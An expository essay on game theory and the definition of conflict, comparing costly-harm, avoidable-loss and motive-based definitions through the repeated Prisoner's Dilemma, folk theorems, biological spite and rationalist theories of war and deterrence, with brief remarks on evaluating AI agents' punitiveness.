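# Whether costly harm that enforces cooperation counts as conflict

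## How harm can hold cooperation together

Agents who share a resource, a market or a border sometimes harm one another on purpose, at a loss to themselves. For example, a village may stop trading with a family that took more than its share of the water, though the village loses the trade too. A country may answer a broken treaty with tariffs that hurt its own importers. Game theorists and social scientists use "punishment" to mean harm that one agent does to another in response to what the other did, whatever the motive. Punishment is enforcement when the punisher uses the harm, or the threat of it, to change what others do.

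Harm that enforces cooperation leaves both sides worse off when it is carried out, but it is also a large part of what keeps agents to their agreements. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) describes punishment as often critical for sustaining cooperation, and gives the example of ordinary legal contracts, in which each party agrees in advance to a penalty for breach. The same act can therefore destroy value, protect it, or do both, which makes conflict hard to define. A definition that covers every costly harm will include the sanctions that enforce a treaty, while one narrow enough to exclude those sanctions may also exclude some destructive fights.

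### A game with a fee for harm

The running example has two players, A and B, who meet repeatedly. In each round, each player chooses to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs common in teaching (Pommey's lecture slides, *Game Theory*, use the same ones). The example adds a step after each round, in which either player may give up 1 to make the other lose 4, which no one receives.

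If the two players meet only once, each does better by defecting, getting 5 rather than 3 if the other cooperates and 1 rather than 0 if the other defects. Neither will accept a loss to harm the other afterwards, since there are no later rounds to influence. Both therefore defect and get 1 each. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. It is also Pareto-inefficient, meaning that another possible outcome is better for at least one player and worse for none. Here, mutual cooperation would give both players 3.

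Repetition changes this, because what a player does in one round can change what the other does in later rounds. The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that an agent gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. A low δ can represent impatience or a high chance that the relationship ends before the next round. A payoff of 3 in every round is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + ... = 3/(1 − δ), which is 30 if δ is 0.9 and 6 if δ is 0.5. An agent's continuation value is the discounted sum of the payoffs it can expect from some point on, and a threat in a repeated game usually works by putting that value at risk.

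The bluntest strategy of this sort is grim trigger: cooperate until the other defects once, then defect forever. Suppose both play it, never use the fee, and A considers defecting. Cooperation is worth 3/(1 − δ) to A. Defection brings 5 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). A does at least as well by cooperating when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, and so

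δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

The numerator is what a defector gains immediately. The denominator is the difference between the defector's payoff in that round and the payoff in each later round. When δ is 0.9, cooperating yields a discounted total of 30 and defecting yields 14, so neither player has a reason to defect. When δ is 0.4, cooperating yields 5 and defecting about 5.7, so cooperation breaks down. Without the fee, no other threat could deter defection better, because a player who always defects gets at least 1 a round whatever the other does.

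If δ is high enough and both players use grim trigger, neither ever defects, so neither ever punishes. Game theorists describe what happens when everyone follows the equilibrium strategies as "on the path" and what would happen only after a deviation as "off the path". Under grim trigger, both players receive 3 every round on the path. A deviation would lead to permanent mutual defection, which would give each player 2 less per round than cooperation. Cooperation depends entirely on the threat of this off-path harm, which an observer would never see carried out.

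### Threats worth carrying out

A threat can seem effective even when the player making it would have no reason to carry it out. Suppose the game lasts a single round, and each player announces that it will pay 1 to take 4 from the other if the other defects. A defector would then end with 5 − 4 = 1 instead of the 3 it would get by cooperating, so if both believe the announcements, both cooperate. This is a Nash equilibrium because neither player gains by changing its strategy alone. But if B defects anyway, A has 0, and punishing B would leave A with −1 and bring no later benefit, since there is no next round. A player who cares only about its own payoff will not punish, and B can work this out beforehand.

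Subgame perfection rules out threats that would not be worth carrying out when the time came. It requires the strategies to form an equilibrium from every point in the game onwards, including points that play should never reach. Grim trigger meets this requirement because, once a defection has happened and each player expects the other to defect forever, defecting yields 1 a round and cooperating yields 0.

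The fee can pass too, if the players will keep playing and the punisher would lose something by holding back. Suppose the victim of a defection is supposed to pay 1 to take 4 from the defector, after which both return to cooperation. If the victim doesn't pay, both defect forever. A defector who is punished ends the round with 1 instead of 3 and gains nothing later, so defecting is never worthwhile. The victim gets −1 + 3δ/(1 − δ) from punishing and δ/(1 − δ) from not punishing, so punishing is at least as good when δ is 1/3 or more. The option to do costly harm therefore lets some players cooperate who are too impatient to do so under grim trigger.

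In this arrangement, the victim accepts a loss because a second threat backs up the first. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, treat this as the general difficulty: punishing has to be in the punishers' own interest, so they must be punished in turn if they fail to do it, and so on without end. In one of their examples, the deviator gets 0 a round during its punishment while the player inflicting it gets −2. A player would accept that only to avoid something worse, and the players who impose the worse outcome need an even stronger inducement. If players did not discount the future, each punishment could run longer than the one before. With discounting, distant rounds hardly count, so lengthening the punishments eventually stops working.

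Their solution for two players is fairly simple. If either player deviates from cooperation, each holds down the other's payoff for a fixed number of rounds, and then both cooperate again. If either deviates during the punishment, the punishment starts over. Both players complete it because that is the quickest way back to the higher payoffs of cooperation.

### What the folk theorem allows

The general result behind these examples is the folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it before anyone published it. It says that if players are patient enough, almost any possible division of payoffs can be an equilibrium of the repeated game, provided each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on that player.

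Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, gave the version closest to grim trigger. Players can sustain any outcome that is better for all of them than an equilibrium of the one-shot game by threatening to return to that equilibrium forever. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that harsher punishments can also be credible, and that these can sustain more outcomes. Their result always holds with two players, but with three or more it requires a condition on the payoffs that makes it possible to reward the players who carried out a punishment. Fudenberg and Maskin (1990), in *Nash and Perfect Equilibria of Discounted Repeated Games*, later gave conditions under which requiring threats to be credible does not shrink the set of equilibrium payoffs once δ is high enough.

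The folk theorem shows that patient players can sustain cooperation, but it doesn't favour that outcome. Permanent mutual defection remains an equilibrium however patient the players are, and so do many exploitative arrangements. Suppose A and B both cooperate in odd rounds, while in even rounds A defects and B still cooperates. A averages about 4 a round and B about 1.5. B still does better than the 1 it would get from permanent defection, so at a δ of 0.85 or more the grim threat keeps B in this arrangement just as it would in the fair one. The fee widens the range of sustainable payoffs in both directions. An opponent who defects and pays the fee in every round can hold a player to 1 − 4 = −3, so sufficiently patient players can lock each other into outcomes worse than mutual defection.

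The division between harm on the path and harm off it also depends on each player seeing exactly what the other did. Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, extended the theorem to players who see only noisy public signals of one another's actions. The central condition is that different players' deviations must produce different patterns of signals, so that it is statistically possible to tell who deviated. But with noisy signals, a run of bad luck can look like defection. If the strategies answer bad signals with punishment, some punishment will occur, and do actual harm, even when everyone has cooperated throughout.

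### Three cases and three definitions

Any definition of conflict has to classify three cases, the first of which is grim-trigger punishment. Player A defects once, perhaps by mistake, and player B defects in every round from then on. A does the same, so each gets a payoff of 1 per round instead of the 3 that mutual cooperation would give. The threat of this punishment may have supported years of cooperation before A defected, but by the time an observer sees the harm, it no longer supports any cooperation between these two players.

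A deterrent threat is a commitment to harm another agent if it takes a given action, made in the hope that the harm won't be needed. B might bind itself, by a contract or by a program it cannot alter, to give up 1 to take 4 from A whenever A defects. Because B can't back out later, the threat works even in a single round, where A would have no reason to believe a mere announcement. A cooperates, and neither agent loses anything. Dafoe and colleagues point out that the ability to commit, which agents need to make credible promises, also lets them make credible threats. B could have used the same kind of commitment to demand something much less fair than cooperation.

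Harm that builds a reputation does real damage early on. B meets a series of partners, each of them once. The first one defects, and B gives up 1 to take 4 from it, although the two will never meet again. On its own, this punishment leaves both worse off. But later partners hear of it and expect the same treatment. If even one of them cooperates where it would otherwise have defected, B gets 3 from that meeting instead of at most 1, which more than makes up for the 1 it gave up. Such harm can benefit the punisher even when everyone knows which round will be the last. In Fudenberg and Maskin's account, a small chance that a player is "crazy" and punishes regardless is enough to give a sane player a reason to appear crazy too.

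Under the costly-harm definition, conflict is harming others at a cost to oneself. Under the avoidable-loss definition, conflict is an outcome that is worse for the parties than another they could have reached. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* similarly defines costly conflict between artificial general intelligences as an outcome that all the agents like less than some other outcome. Under the motive definition, costly harm is conflict when an agent wants the harm for its own sake, but not when the harm is a means to cooperation.

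### Why the choice matters for testing AI agents

The choice between these matters in practice because researchers have begun to test AI agents for traits that lead to conflict, and they need to know what counts as conflict. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, a call for research proposals, lists punitiveness as a trait that can enhance cooperation or make conflict more likely, depending on context. The call concerns propensities, what a system tends to do, rather than capabilities, what it can do. Dafoe and colleagues had earlier asked whether researchers could build environments to test AI agents' disposition to coerce, while acknowledging that coercion and cooperation are hard to distinguish.

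If a test penalized agents for every costly harm, an agent that never punishes would get the best score. In the running example, such an agent gets 0 in every round against a steady defector if it also always cooperates. The Cooperative AI Foundation warns against confusing cooperativeness with altruism in this way, because few people would deploy an agent so easy to exploit. A test that excused all punishment of defectors would be too lenient. Clifton describes an unforgiving agent, which would rather punish its counterpart indefinitely than settle for anything but its preferred terms. If those terms are mutual cooperation, its moves after a defection could be identical to those of a grim-trigger player, even though the unforgiving agent wants the punishment to continue and the grim-trigger player would have preferred never to start it.

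A tester also cannot assume that punishment by AI agents brings the benefits it often brings among people. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) starts from the open question of whether language models will spend their own resources to enforce cooperation at all.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compares language models with people in a game where players contribute to a common pot. The option to punish raised people's final-round contributions by about twelve tokens, while the models' contributions fell by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. The models often punished the most conspicuous contributor.

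## The view that harming others at one's own cost is conflict, whatever it is for

Under the costly-harm definition, a player who gives up 1 unit of payoff to take 4 from a defector is in conflict with that defector, because both end up with less than they could have had. This holds whether the harm restores cooperation, settles a grudge or frightens someone who is watching.

### The case for judging the act alone

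An observer can check whether a choice harmed someone else and cost the chooser money without knowing what the chooser wanted. This is a large practical advantage, because motives are hard to establish even in controlled experiments. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) estimates from people's choices how much weight they give to a stranger's payoff, and reports a negative weight for a third of them. That looks like spite, meaning a wish to see the other person worse off for its own sake. But according to the study, some of it may be strategy, since punishing a stranger can benefit the punisher if the two expect to meet again. An observer who only checks whether a choice cost both people money doesn't have to decide between these explanations.

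The definition also takes account of the victim's loss. The defector loses 4 whatever the punisher's reason, and nobody else receives it. If the definition depended on the punisher's purpose, an observer might record no conflict between two parties who were steadily ruining each other, as long as each believed it was enforcing cooperation.

Almost anyone who harms another can describe the harm as enforcement. A government that blockades its neighbour will usually accuse the neighbour of breaking an agreement, and the neighbour will accuse the government of breaking a different one. If enforcement did not count as conflict, both would have reason to say they were enforcing, and an observer would have to work out who broke which agreement first. Such claims are also open to doubt, since Raihani and Bshary (2019) argue in *Punishment*, a review of the evidence on people, that punishers are often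 competing with their targets rather than deterring them.

Experimenters who study destructive behaviour already use a measure close to this one. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), some participants earned a bonus of up to 100 tokens, worth £1, by solving tasks. Others received 40 tokens, which they could spend to destroy part or all of someone's bonus. Nobody gained from the destruction, and the experimenters told participants so. They describe the choice as "purely antisocial", but they designed the experiment so that the main reason to destroy a bonus would be that its owner had looked up an answer from a capable language model and so hadn't deserved it. Some participants may therefore have thought they were punishing a cheat, but the experimenters recorded their spending in the same way as anyone else's.

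In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects, and a rejection leaves both with nothing. Rejecting an offer of a tenth of the sum is costly harm, because the responder loses that tenth and the proposer loses the rest. Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty (2025), in *Prejudice driven spite*, define spite as harming others even at a personal cost, but in their model the word applies to players who demand a high share while offering a low one. Players who both demand and offer a high share count as fair. Both kinds of player reject the same low offer, with the same losses on both sides, so the labels depend on more than the rejection itself. Under the costly-harm definition, both rejections count as conflict.

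Researchers in this area usually call these acts "antisocial" or "spiteful". Calling them conflict is a further claim that depends heavily on what "cost" and "harm" mean.

### What the test compares

Suppose player i chooses an act a that affects player j, when i could have chosen a′ instead. Hold fixed what everyone else does. Then a is costly harm if

u_i(a) < u_i(a′) and u_j(a) < u_j(a′),

where u_i and u_j are the two players' payoffs. The same alternative has to be better for both. Otherwise i could count as bearing a cost because one option would have paid it more, and as doing harm because some quite different option would have spared j.

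The payoffs must also be material, such as money, points or offspring. If they included everything a player cares about, a player who enjoys revenge would gain by taking it, and an act chosen freely and with full knowledge could hardly ever be costly. The test can be applied without asking about motives only if any satisfaction a player gets from the harm is left out.

The fine in the running example counts as conflict on this view. After A defects on a cooperating B, A has 5 and B has 0. If B pays the fee to fine A, A has 1 and B has −1, so both would have been better off if B had kept its money.

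Grim trigger fails the test. Once A is defecting in every round, B gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating, so B gains from the same defection that holds A down to 1 instead of 5. Defecting costs B something only in comparison with a joint return to cooperation, where each would get 3, and B can't choose that alone. Raihani and Bshary similarly prefer to reserve "punishment" for acts that are at least temporarily costly, which leaves out exploiting a cheat in return or withholding benefits from it.

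A's original defection isn't costly harm either, since it raised A's payoff from 3 to 5 while taking 3 from B. The view therefore counts only one of the example's three harmful acts as conflict, the fine. This is awkward because the fine destroys 5 in total, once, and both players can go back to cooperating afterwards. Grim trigger permanently lowers each player's payoff by 2 a round, which at a δ of 0.9 is a discounted loss of 20 each, counted from the first round of punishment, yet it doesn't count as conflict. The view also excludes profitable aggression, such as a country seizing its neighbour's oil field and coming out ahead, though most people would call the seizure conflict.

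A defender of the view could stop holding the other player's move fixed. Grim trigger would then count as conflict, because both players would prefer mutual cooperation to what they are getting. But that means judging the outcome the two players produce together, as the avoidable-loss definition does.

### Worse off than what?

Even for one player's act, "worse off" needs a point of comparison. *No-harm principle, rationality, and Pareto optimality in games* (Hargreaves Heap and Ismail, 2022) treats harm as a reduction in a player's payoff relative to one of the game's outcomes, without arguing for which outcome to use. The choice matters a great deal for the fine, which leaves A with 1 and B with −1.

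| Point of comparison | A's loss | B's loss |
|---|---|---|
| A defects and B does not pay (5, 0) | 4 | 1 |
| Both cooperate (3, 3) | 2 | 4 |
| Both defect (1, 1) | 0 | 2 |

Compared with mutual defection, the fine harms only B, who paid to impose it. B could argue for that baseline because A had no right to the proceeds of cheating. A could argue that it had 5 until B intervened. They would then agree about every payoff but disagree about whether B had harmed A.

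For their main result, Hargreaves Heap and Ismail add a constraint to games based on John Stuart Mill's principle that people may do as they like so long as they don't harm others. They measure harm against a reference outcome, where play begins. Players take turns, and each may move to another outcome, propose to stay at the current one, or pass, but nobody may propose to stay where another player is worse off than at the reference outcome. If the reference outcome in a Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection, neither player can settle on exploiting the other, and farsighted players end up cooperating.

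Every reference point leads to a Pareto-efficient outcome in this way, and each Pareto-efficient outcome has a reference point that supports it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, these outcomes include one player exploiting the other, because any change would leave the exploiter with less. If this exploitation is the baseline, the exploited player's resistance counts as the harm.

The formal test has a similar problem with the phrase "could have chosen a′ instead". If a′ can be any alternative, the test is far too broad, because a player who accidentally overlooks the best move for everybody would be doing costly harm. The obvious fix is to compare the act with doing nothing. That works for the fee, which a player can choose not to pay, and for the token experiment, where players can leave other people's earnings alone.

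Comparing an act with doing nothing works less well in the Prisoner's Dilemma, since neither cooperating nor defecting amounts to doing nothing. It also doesn't settle the case of the village that stops trading with a family that took too much water. Both sides lose compared with continued trade, but neither loses compared with having no dealings at all, which the village may regard as its right.

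### Counting the later rounds

The payoffs so far are for a single round, but a player who pays to fine another may gain from it in later rounds. In the arrangement described earlier, both players return to cooperation if B fines A, and both defect forever if B doesn't. Fining A costs B 1 now and preserves 2 in every later round, worth 2δ/(1 − δ) in total. That covers the fee when δ is 1/3 or more, so for a B at least that patient, the fine isn't a net cost once later rounds are counted.

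A loses 4 to the fine and, like B, gains 2 a round afterwards. If 2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 4, which means δ ≥ 2/3, A is no worse off than if B had not imposed the fine. The table gives the fine's net effect on each player, compared with B not imposing it and both defecting from then on.

| δ | Later value preserved for each | Net effect on B | Net effect on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.67 | −0.33 | −3.33 |
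| 0.5 | 2 | +1 | −2 |
| 0.9 | 18 | +17 | +14 |

When δ is 0.25, the fine is costly harm. When δ is 0.5, B gains at A's expense, and when it is 0.9, both gain, even though A lost 4 to the fine. These results assume that the players would have defected permanently if B hadn't fined A. If they would have gone back to cooperating anyway, B lost 1 and A lost 4 for nothing. The lifetime count therefore also depends on a baseline, which is what the players would have done without the fine, and an observer who sees only the fine can't know that.

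The result for B generalises. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a punisher never gets a higher continuation value by skipping a punishment that its strategy calls for. Harm is costly only if the actor had a better option, so no equilibrium enforcement is conflict when payoffs are counted over a lifetime. This holds even for Fudenberg and Maskin's punisher, who gets −2 a round, as long as stopping would be worse.

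That doesn't save the costly-harm definition, because the argument against it didn't depend on what the punishment enforces. Suppose A and B have the lopsided arrangement in which A defects in every even round while B always cooperates. Whenever B refuses, A gives up 1 to take 4 from B, and both will defect forever if A ever breaks the arrangement or lets a refusal pass. A does far better with the arrangement than without it, so if A is patient, it gains by punishing refusals. B submits because refusing in an even round would gain it 1 but lose it 4. A's punishments are equilibrium behaviour and don't reduce its continuation value.

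So counting payoffs over a lifetime gives up one of the main attractions of the view. When each round is judged separately, A's fines count as conflict even if A calls them enforcement. Once later payoffs are included, a patient A can avoid that verdict without calling the fines enforcement, because its later gains can outweigh what it loses by imposing them.

### How biologists count the cost

Evolutionary biologists also classify behaviour by who gains and who loses, measured in offspring. *Social semantics* (West, Griffin and Gardner, 2007) sets out a scheme that goes back to W. D. Hamilton. Behaviour is mutual benefit if both the actor and the recipient gain, altruism if the actor loses and the recipient gains, selfishness if the actor gains and the recipient loses, and spite if both lose. Hamilton adopted the term "spite" in 1970. In this biological sense, it does not imply any attitude,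 and even bacteria can display it.

West and colleagues stress that these effects are measured over a lifetime and in absolute terms, by how many of the actor's offspring survive rather than by whether the actor outdoes its neighbours. If the payoffs in the table above were offspring, the fine would count as biological spite at a δ of 0.25, selfishness at 0.5 and mutual benefit at 0.9.

Much harmful behaviour no longer qualifies as spite when its effects on the actor are counted over a lifetime. *Spite* (Foster, Wenseleers and Ratnieks, 2001) lists cases that Hamilton regarded as selfish. Male bowerbirds wreck the bowers of other males, which reduces their competitors' breeding success. The larvae of one kind of mosquito kill other larvae near them shortly before turning into pupae, but don't eat all of them. The killing protects them as pupae, when they are helpless and other larvae would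 eat them.

This view also counts punishment as conflict when it brings the punisher a later return. Raihani and Bshary report a classic definition of punishment by Clutton-Brock and Parker (1995), in which the victim of a cheat accepts a temporary loss to reduce the cheat's payoff, and later gains because the cheat becomes more cooperative. The fine fits this definition if B is patient enough. West and colleagues say that punishment should be called "selfish punishment" when it benefits the punisher by increasing cooperation in its group. They also warn against calling punishment altruistic without a detailed analysis, since it can be selfish, altruistic or spiteful.

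Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, show how the accounting can go wrong. They use Hamilton's rule, under which natural selection favours a trait if −C + RB > 0, where C is the cost to the actor, B is the benefit to the recipient and R is their genetic relatedness. Harm makes B negative. If the actor also bears a real cost, selection can favour the harm only when R is negative too, meaning that the victim is genetically less similar to the actor than the beneficiaries are.

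Earlier models had nonetheless predicted that animals in small populations would spitefully hold larger territories than they needed, without singling out particular victims. Patel and colleagues argue that those models left part of the actor's own benefit out of C. A large territory lowers the owner's fertility, but it also leaves the owner's offspring with fewer young to compete with. Once C includes this reduced competition, the behaviour is selfish. A round-by-round count of the fine makes the same omission, since it includes B's fee but not the 2 a round that the fee preserves.

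A feedback benefit doesn't always require the target to change its behaviour. A player who pays 1 to take 4 from a rival gains 3 relative to that rival. If the two compete for the same limited resources, that gain may be worth more than the 1 it cost. Raihani and Bshary suggest that selection could have favoured punishment for this reason alone.

The same act can also be both biological spite and enforcement. Honeybee workers eat the eggs that other workers lay, which biologists call policing. Foster and colleagues class it as spite, because the workers spend time and energy killing other workers' sons and gain no offspring by it. The colony rears one of the queen's sons for every worker's son that dies. A worker's relatedness is about 0.15 to the males it kills and 0.25 to the males that replace them, so selection can favour policing. Policing is also enforcement, because it keeps reproduction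 with the queen. The lifetime count separates harm that brings the actor a net benefit from harm that doesn't, but it doesn't separate enforcement from mere destruction.

The division is also hard to apply. West and Gardner (2010), in *Altruism, Spite, and Greenbeards*, list whether spite really exists in nature among the key debates in their field. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* attributes the rarity of examples partly to the difficulty of showing conclusively that an apparently spiteful act could never benefit the actor later. An observer who uses the lifetime count can ignore the actor's motives but must know how the act affects the actor over the rest of its life. Foster and colleagues point out that sterile insects make unusually clear cases because they have no later reproduction that the act could increase.

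### Harm that nothing repays

Some punishment in games is just as clearly costly harm, whether payoffs are counted by round or over a lifetime. If B pays the fee in a round that both players know to be the last, or when the two meet only once, B cannot recover the loss later. Neither can a third party, C, who sees A cheat B, pays 1 to take 4 from A, and never deals with either of them again or with anyone who hears about it. No subgame-perfect equilibrium among players who care only about their own material payoffs includes such punishment.

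Raihani and Bshary report that participants in laboratory games pay to punish when nobody else observes it, when they will not meet the target again, and when other players share the benefits.

Researchers sometimes call this punishment "altruistic", which makes "conflict" an odd name for it. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* explains that the defector may cooperate with the next person it meets, so the benefit goes to that person and not to the punisher. If A's next partner cooperates and A now does too, the partner gets 3 instead of 0. The costly-harm definition counts A's and C's losses but not the partner's gain. That may be enough for someone who wants to know whether A and C are in conflict, but the partner's payoff matters most to someone who wants to know whether C's act supports cooperation.

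It is often uncertain whether a punisher will benefit later from having punished. Raihani and Bshary observe that third-party punishment seems puzzling largely because theorists assume that the punisher and the target will not interact again. Punishers may still benefit if their later partners know their reputation, which is most likely in close-knit populations.

If B punishes to build a reputation, whether it was in conflict with its first partner can depend on when a later partner, whom neither of them has met, decides to cooperate. Winning over one later partner is worth at least 2 to B, which at a δ of 0.9 covers the fee if it happens within the next six rounds. If it happens only once, and later than that, the gain may not cover the fee.

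*The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* argues that people may be committed to punishing because the commitment protects them from defection. The gain comes from having the commitment, even if each act of punishment is a loss. An experiment in which nobody can learn of the commitment removes this benefit and shows only the cost to the punisher.

A deterrent threat is the extreme case. If A cooperates, there is no harm to classify. If A defects anyway, both players lose, but B has already bound itself to carry out the threat, so the formal test has no alternative to compare with the harm. The test can apply only to B's earlier decision to bind itself, which may well have been B's best option.

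## The view that only avoidable loss is conflict

The avoidable-loss definition counts a loss as conflict if some other possible outcome would have been better for all the players, regardless of whose act led to the loss. Two players stuck in permanent defection are therefore in conflict, but two who cooperate for years because each fears the other's grim trigger are not.

### Why wars are puzzling

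Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that even if each side expects to gain more from a war than the war will cost it, both would do better to agree on a settlement beforehand and save the lives and money. Many historians and political scientists believe that most wars happened because leaders wanted them and thought the gamble worth the cost, but Fearon argues that this doesn't explain why the two sides failed to settle. Powell (2006) calls this question the "inefficiency puzzle of war". Because fighting usually destroys resources, some division of the original resources would usually have given each side more than it has after the war.

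In Fearon's example, two states are dividing $100. If they go to war, each pays $20 and has an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each on average, and a risk-neutral state should refuse anything less. But both states would prefer any split that gives each at least $31 to going to war.

Suppose two sides, A and B, are in dispute over something worth 1. A would win a war with probability p, and war would cost the two sides c_A and c_B. A would rather fight than accept less than p − c_A, and B would rather fight than let A have more than p + c_B. Both sides would prefer any share for A between those limits to war. The distance between the limits is c_A + c_B, so a more destructive war widens the range of settlements that both sides would prefer to fighting.

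This result assumes that neither state likes gambling and that they can divide what is at stake. Fearon doubts that indivisibility often prevents a settlement, because states can usually pay each other or bring other issues into the bargain. For example, the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it.

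Fearon describes war as inefficient "ex post", meaning that both sides would have been better off reaching the same settlement without fighting. His one exception is states that enjoy fighting for its own sake.

### What counts as avoidable

*When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) applies the puzzle to artificial general intelligences. The earlier definition of costly conflict, an outcome that all the agents involved like less than some other outcome, comes from a post in the same series.

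In that post, Clifton gives three main reasons why rational agents might end up in conflict. They may have private information about their strength or willingness to fight, so that one gambles on the other giving way. They may be unable to bind themselves to a settlement that both would like, as in the single-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Or they may miscoordinate, for instance when each commits to a demand before learning the other's, and the two demands are incompatible.

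A loss can be avoidable even if neither agent could have avoided it alone. Mutual defection in a single round counts as conflict because mutual cooperation was among the possible outcomes.

It is less clear whether a loss was avoidable when the better outcome would have required something the agents lacked. Suppose two countries want a holy site that they can't divide. They could draw lots for it, but as Clifton points out, the loser would have no reason to give up the site unless it had bound itself to do so. The Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* describes a lottery of this kind, taken from Powell's work. If a territory is worth d, a war costs each country c, and one country would win with probability p, then fighting is worth pd − c to that country and (1 − p)d − c to the other. If both trust a simulator of the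 war, they can award the territory to the winner of a simulated war, and each saves c.

Clifton's post can be read either way on whether a war over the site is conflict if the countries have no such lottery. A footnote says that fighting over an indivisible issue is not inefficient for the agents, but the appendix lists indivisibility, combined with an inability to randomise, among the causes of inefficient outcomes. These statements are compatible only if they use different sets of possible outcomes. If a lottery counts as possible only once the countries can hold one, then the invention of a trustworthy simulator could make the same battle, with the same casualties, count as conflict.

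### Punishment that someone carries out

Under the avoidable-loss definition, the fine in the running example is conflict because it leaves A with 1 and B with −1 when they could have had 3 each. It remains conflict when later rounds count, which distinguishes this definition from the costly-harm one. Even if both players are patient enough to gain from the fine, both would have gained more if A had cooperated from the start and B had kept its money.

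Harm that builds a reputation usually counts as conflict on this view too. Fearon describes leaders who choose a destructive war because making a deal would lead other states to think their country would suffer heavily from fighting. People sometimes explain the American interventions in Korea and Vietnam this way. A small nation may also fight a losing war against a large one to show that it is hard to subjugate, and it might gain from this in the long run. But Fearon treats such wars as a result of private information. If the nation could have proved its resolve without fighting, it would have earned the same reputation, and both sides would have avoided the losses of the war.

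The definition applies to a small fine as much as to a catastrophic war. Clifton concedes that this is arguably a limitation, because defining conflict by inefficiency doesn't single out the worst conflicts. Agents may accept some inefficiency as part of a bargaining method that avoids a much worse conflict.

### Threats that work and threats that fail

If nobody triggers a punishment, there is no loss, and so no conflict. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) describes a threat as a declaration that one will respond to a certain event in a way one would clearly prefer not to if it occurred. He remarks that a threat, unlike a promise, "is costly when it fails" rather than when it succeeds. He similarly writes in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that the power to hurt is "most successful when held in reserve".

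For example, suppose the victim of an attack loses 10 and the attacker gains 4. If the victim retaliates, the attacker loses 20 and the victim loses another 5.

| Outcome | Victim | Attacker | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attack, no retaliation | −10 | +4 | −6 |
| Attack and retaliation | −15 | −16 | −31 |

If the victim never retaliates, the attacker always attacks, and they lose a combined 6 each time. If the victim instead commits to retaliating and the attacker knows this, the attacker would get −16 by attacking and 0 by holding back, so it holds back.

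The threat can work even if the attacker isn't sure the victim will carry it out. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø, 2026) models a coalition of states that votes on whether to retaliate. An attacker strikes only if the chance of retaliation is below B/(B + C), where B is its gain from an unanswered attack and C is its loss from an answered one. Here B is 4 and C is 16, so any chance of retaliation above 4/20, or 0.2, should deter the attacker.

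Schelling gives several reasons why a threat might fail anyway. The victim may have misjudged what the attacker wants or failed to make the threat convincing. The attacker may have already committed itself to attacking, or may be unable to comply. Suppose that for reasons like these, the attacker still attacks 5% of the time, and the victim always retaliates. The expected total loss is then 0.05 × 31 = 1.55, compared with 6 when there was no threat. The threat reduces the total loss as long as it fails less than about 19% of the time, since 6/31 is roughly 0.19. (Whether a gentler retaliation would have deterred the attacker just as well is a separate matter.)

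The victim has the same policy throughout, but under the avoidable-loss definition it is in conflict with the attacker only in the 5% of cases where the threat fails. This is because the definition classifies outcomes, and the outcome when the threat fails is very different from the outcome when it works. The result may still seem strange, since we might think that two countries with missiles aimed at each other are in conflict even if neither ever fires. Whether the victim should make the threat depends on the attacks it prevents as well as on its failures, but a record of conflicts would include only the failures, each as a loss of 31.

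Deterrence can also do harm when nobody has attacked. In Aambø's model, the coalition may retaliate because it mistakes an accident for an attack or blames the wrong adversary. In the example, the innocent party would then lose 20 and the party that retaliated would lose 5. False alarms also weaken the threat, because holding back no longer guarantees safety. If the victim retaliates with probability r after an attack and with probability f when there was none, attacking is worth 4 − 20r to the attacker and holding back is worth −20f. The threat therefore deters only if r − f is more than 0.2. If the victim always retaliates, the attacker does better by attacking, because it gets −16 instead of −20.

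Even a threat that works perfectly may involve some loss. *The Causes of War* (Slantchev 2005) includes the costs of peace among the mechanisms that can lead rational actors to fight, and keeping a deterrent ready is one such cost. If the victim loses 1 each time by staying ready, the expected total loss rises from 1.55 to 2.55, which is still well below 6.

Whether that upkeep counts as conflict depends on the wording of the definition. Peace without the upkeep would be better for the victim and no worse for the attacker, so armed peace is Pareto-inefficient in the usual sense. But Clifton's definition requires an outcome that all the agents prefer, and the attacker is indifferent, so armed peace isn't conflict under that definition. If both sides spend resources to stay armed, both would prefer to disarm together, and armed peace is conflict on either wording.

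### Whose losses count

A more serious problem for the definition is that, under a Pareto test, an attack counts as conflict only if the victim retaliates. In the table, an unanswered attack leaves the victim with −10 and the attacker with +4. The attacker prefers this to either of the other outcomes, so no outcome is better for both, and the attack isn't conflict. If the victim retaliates, the result is −15 and −16, and both would have preferred no attack, so this is conflict. Likewise, in the running example, A's successful defection, which gives A 5 and B 0, isn't conflict, but B's fine is.

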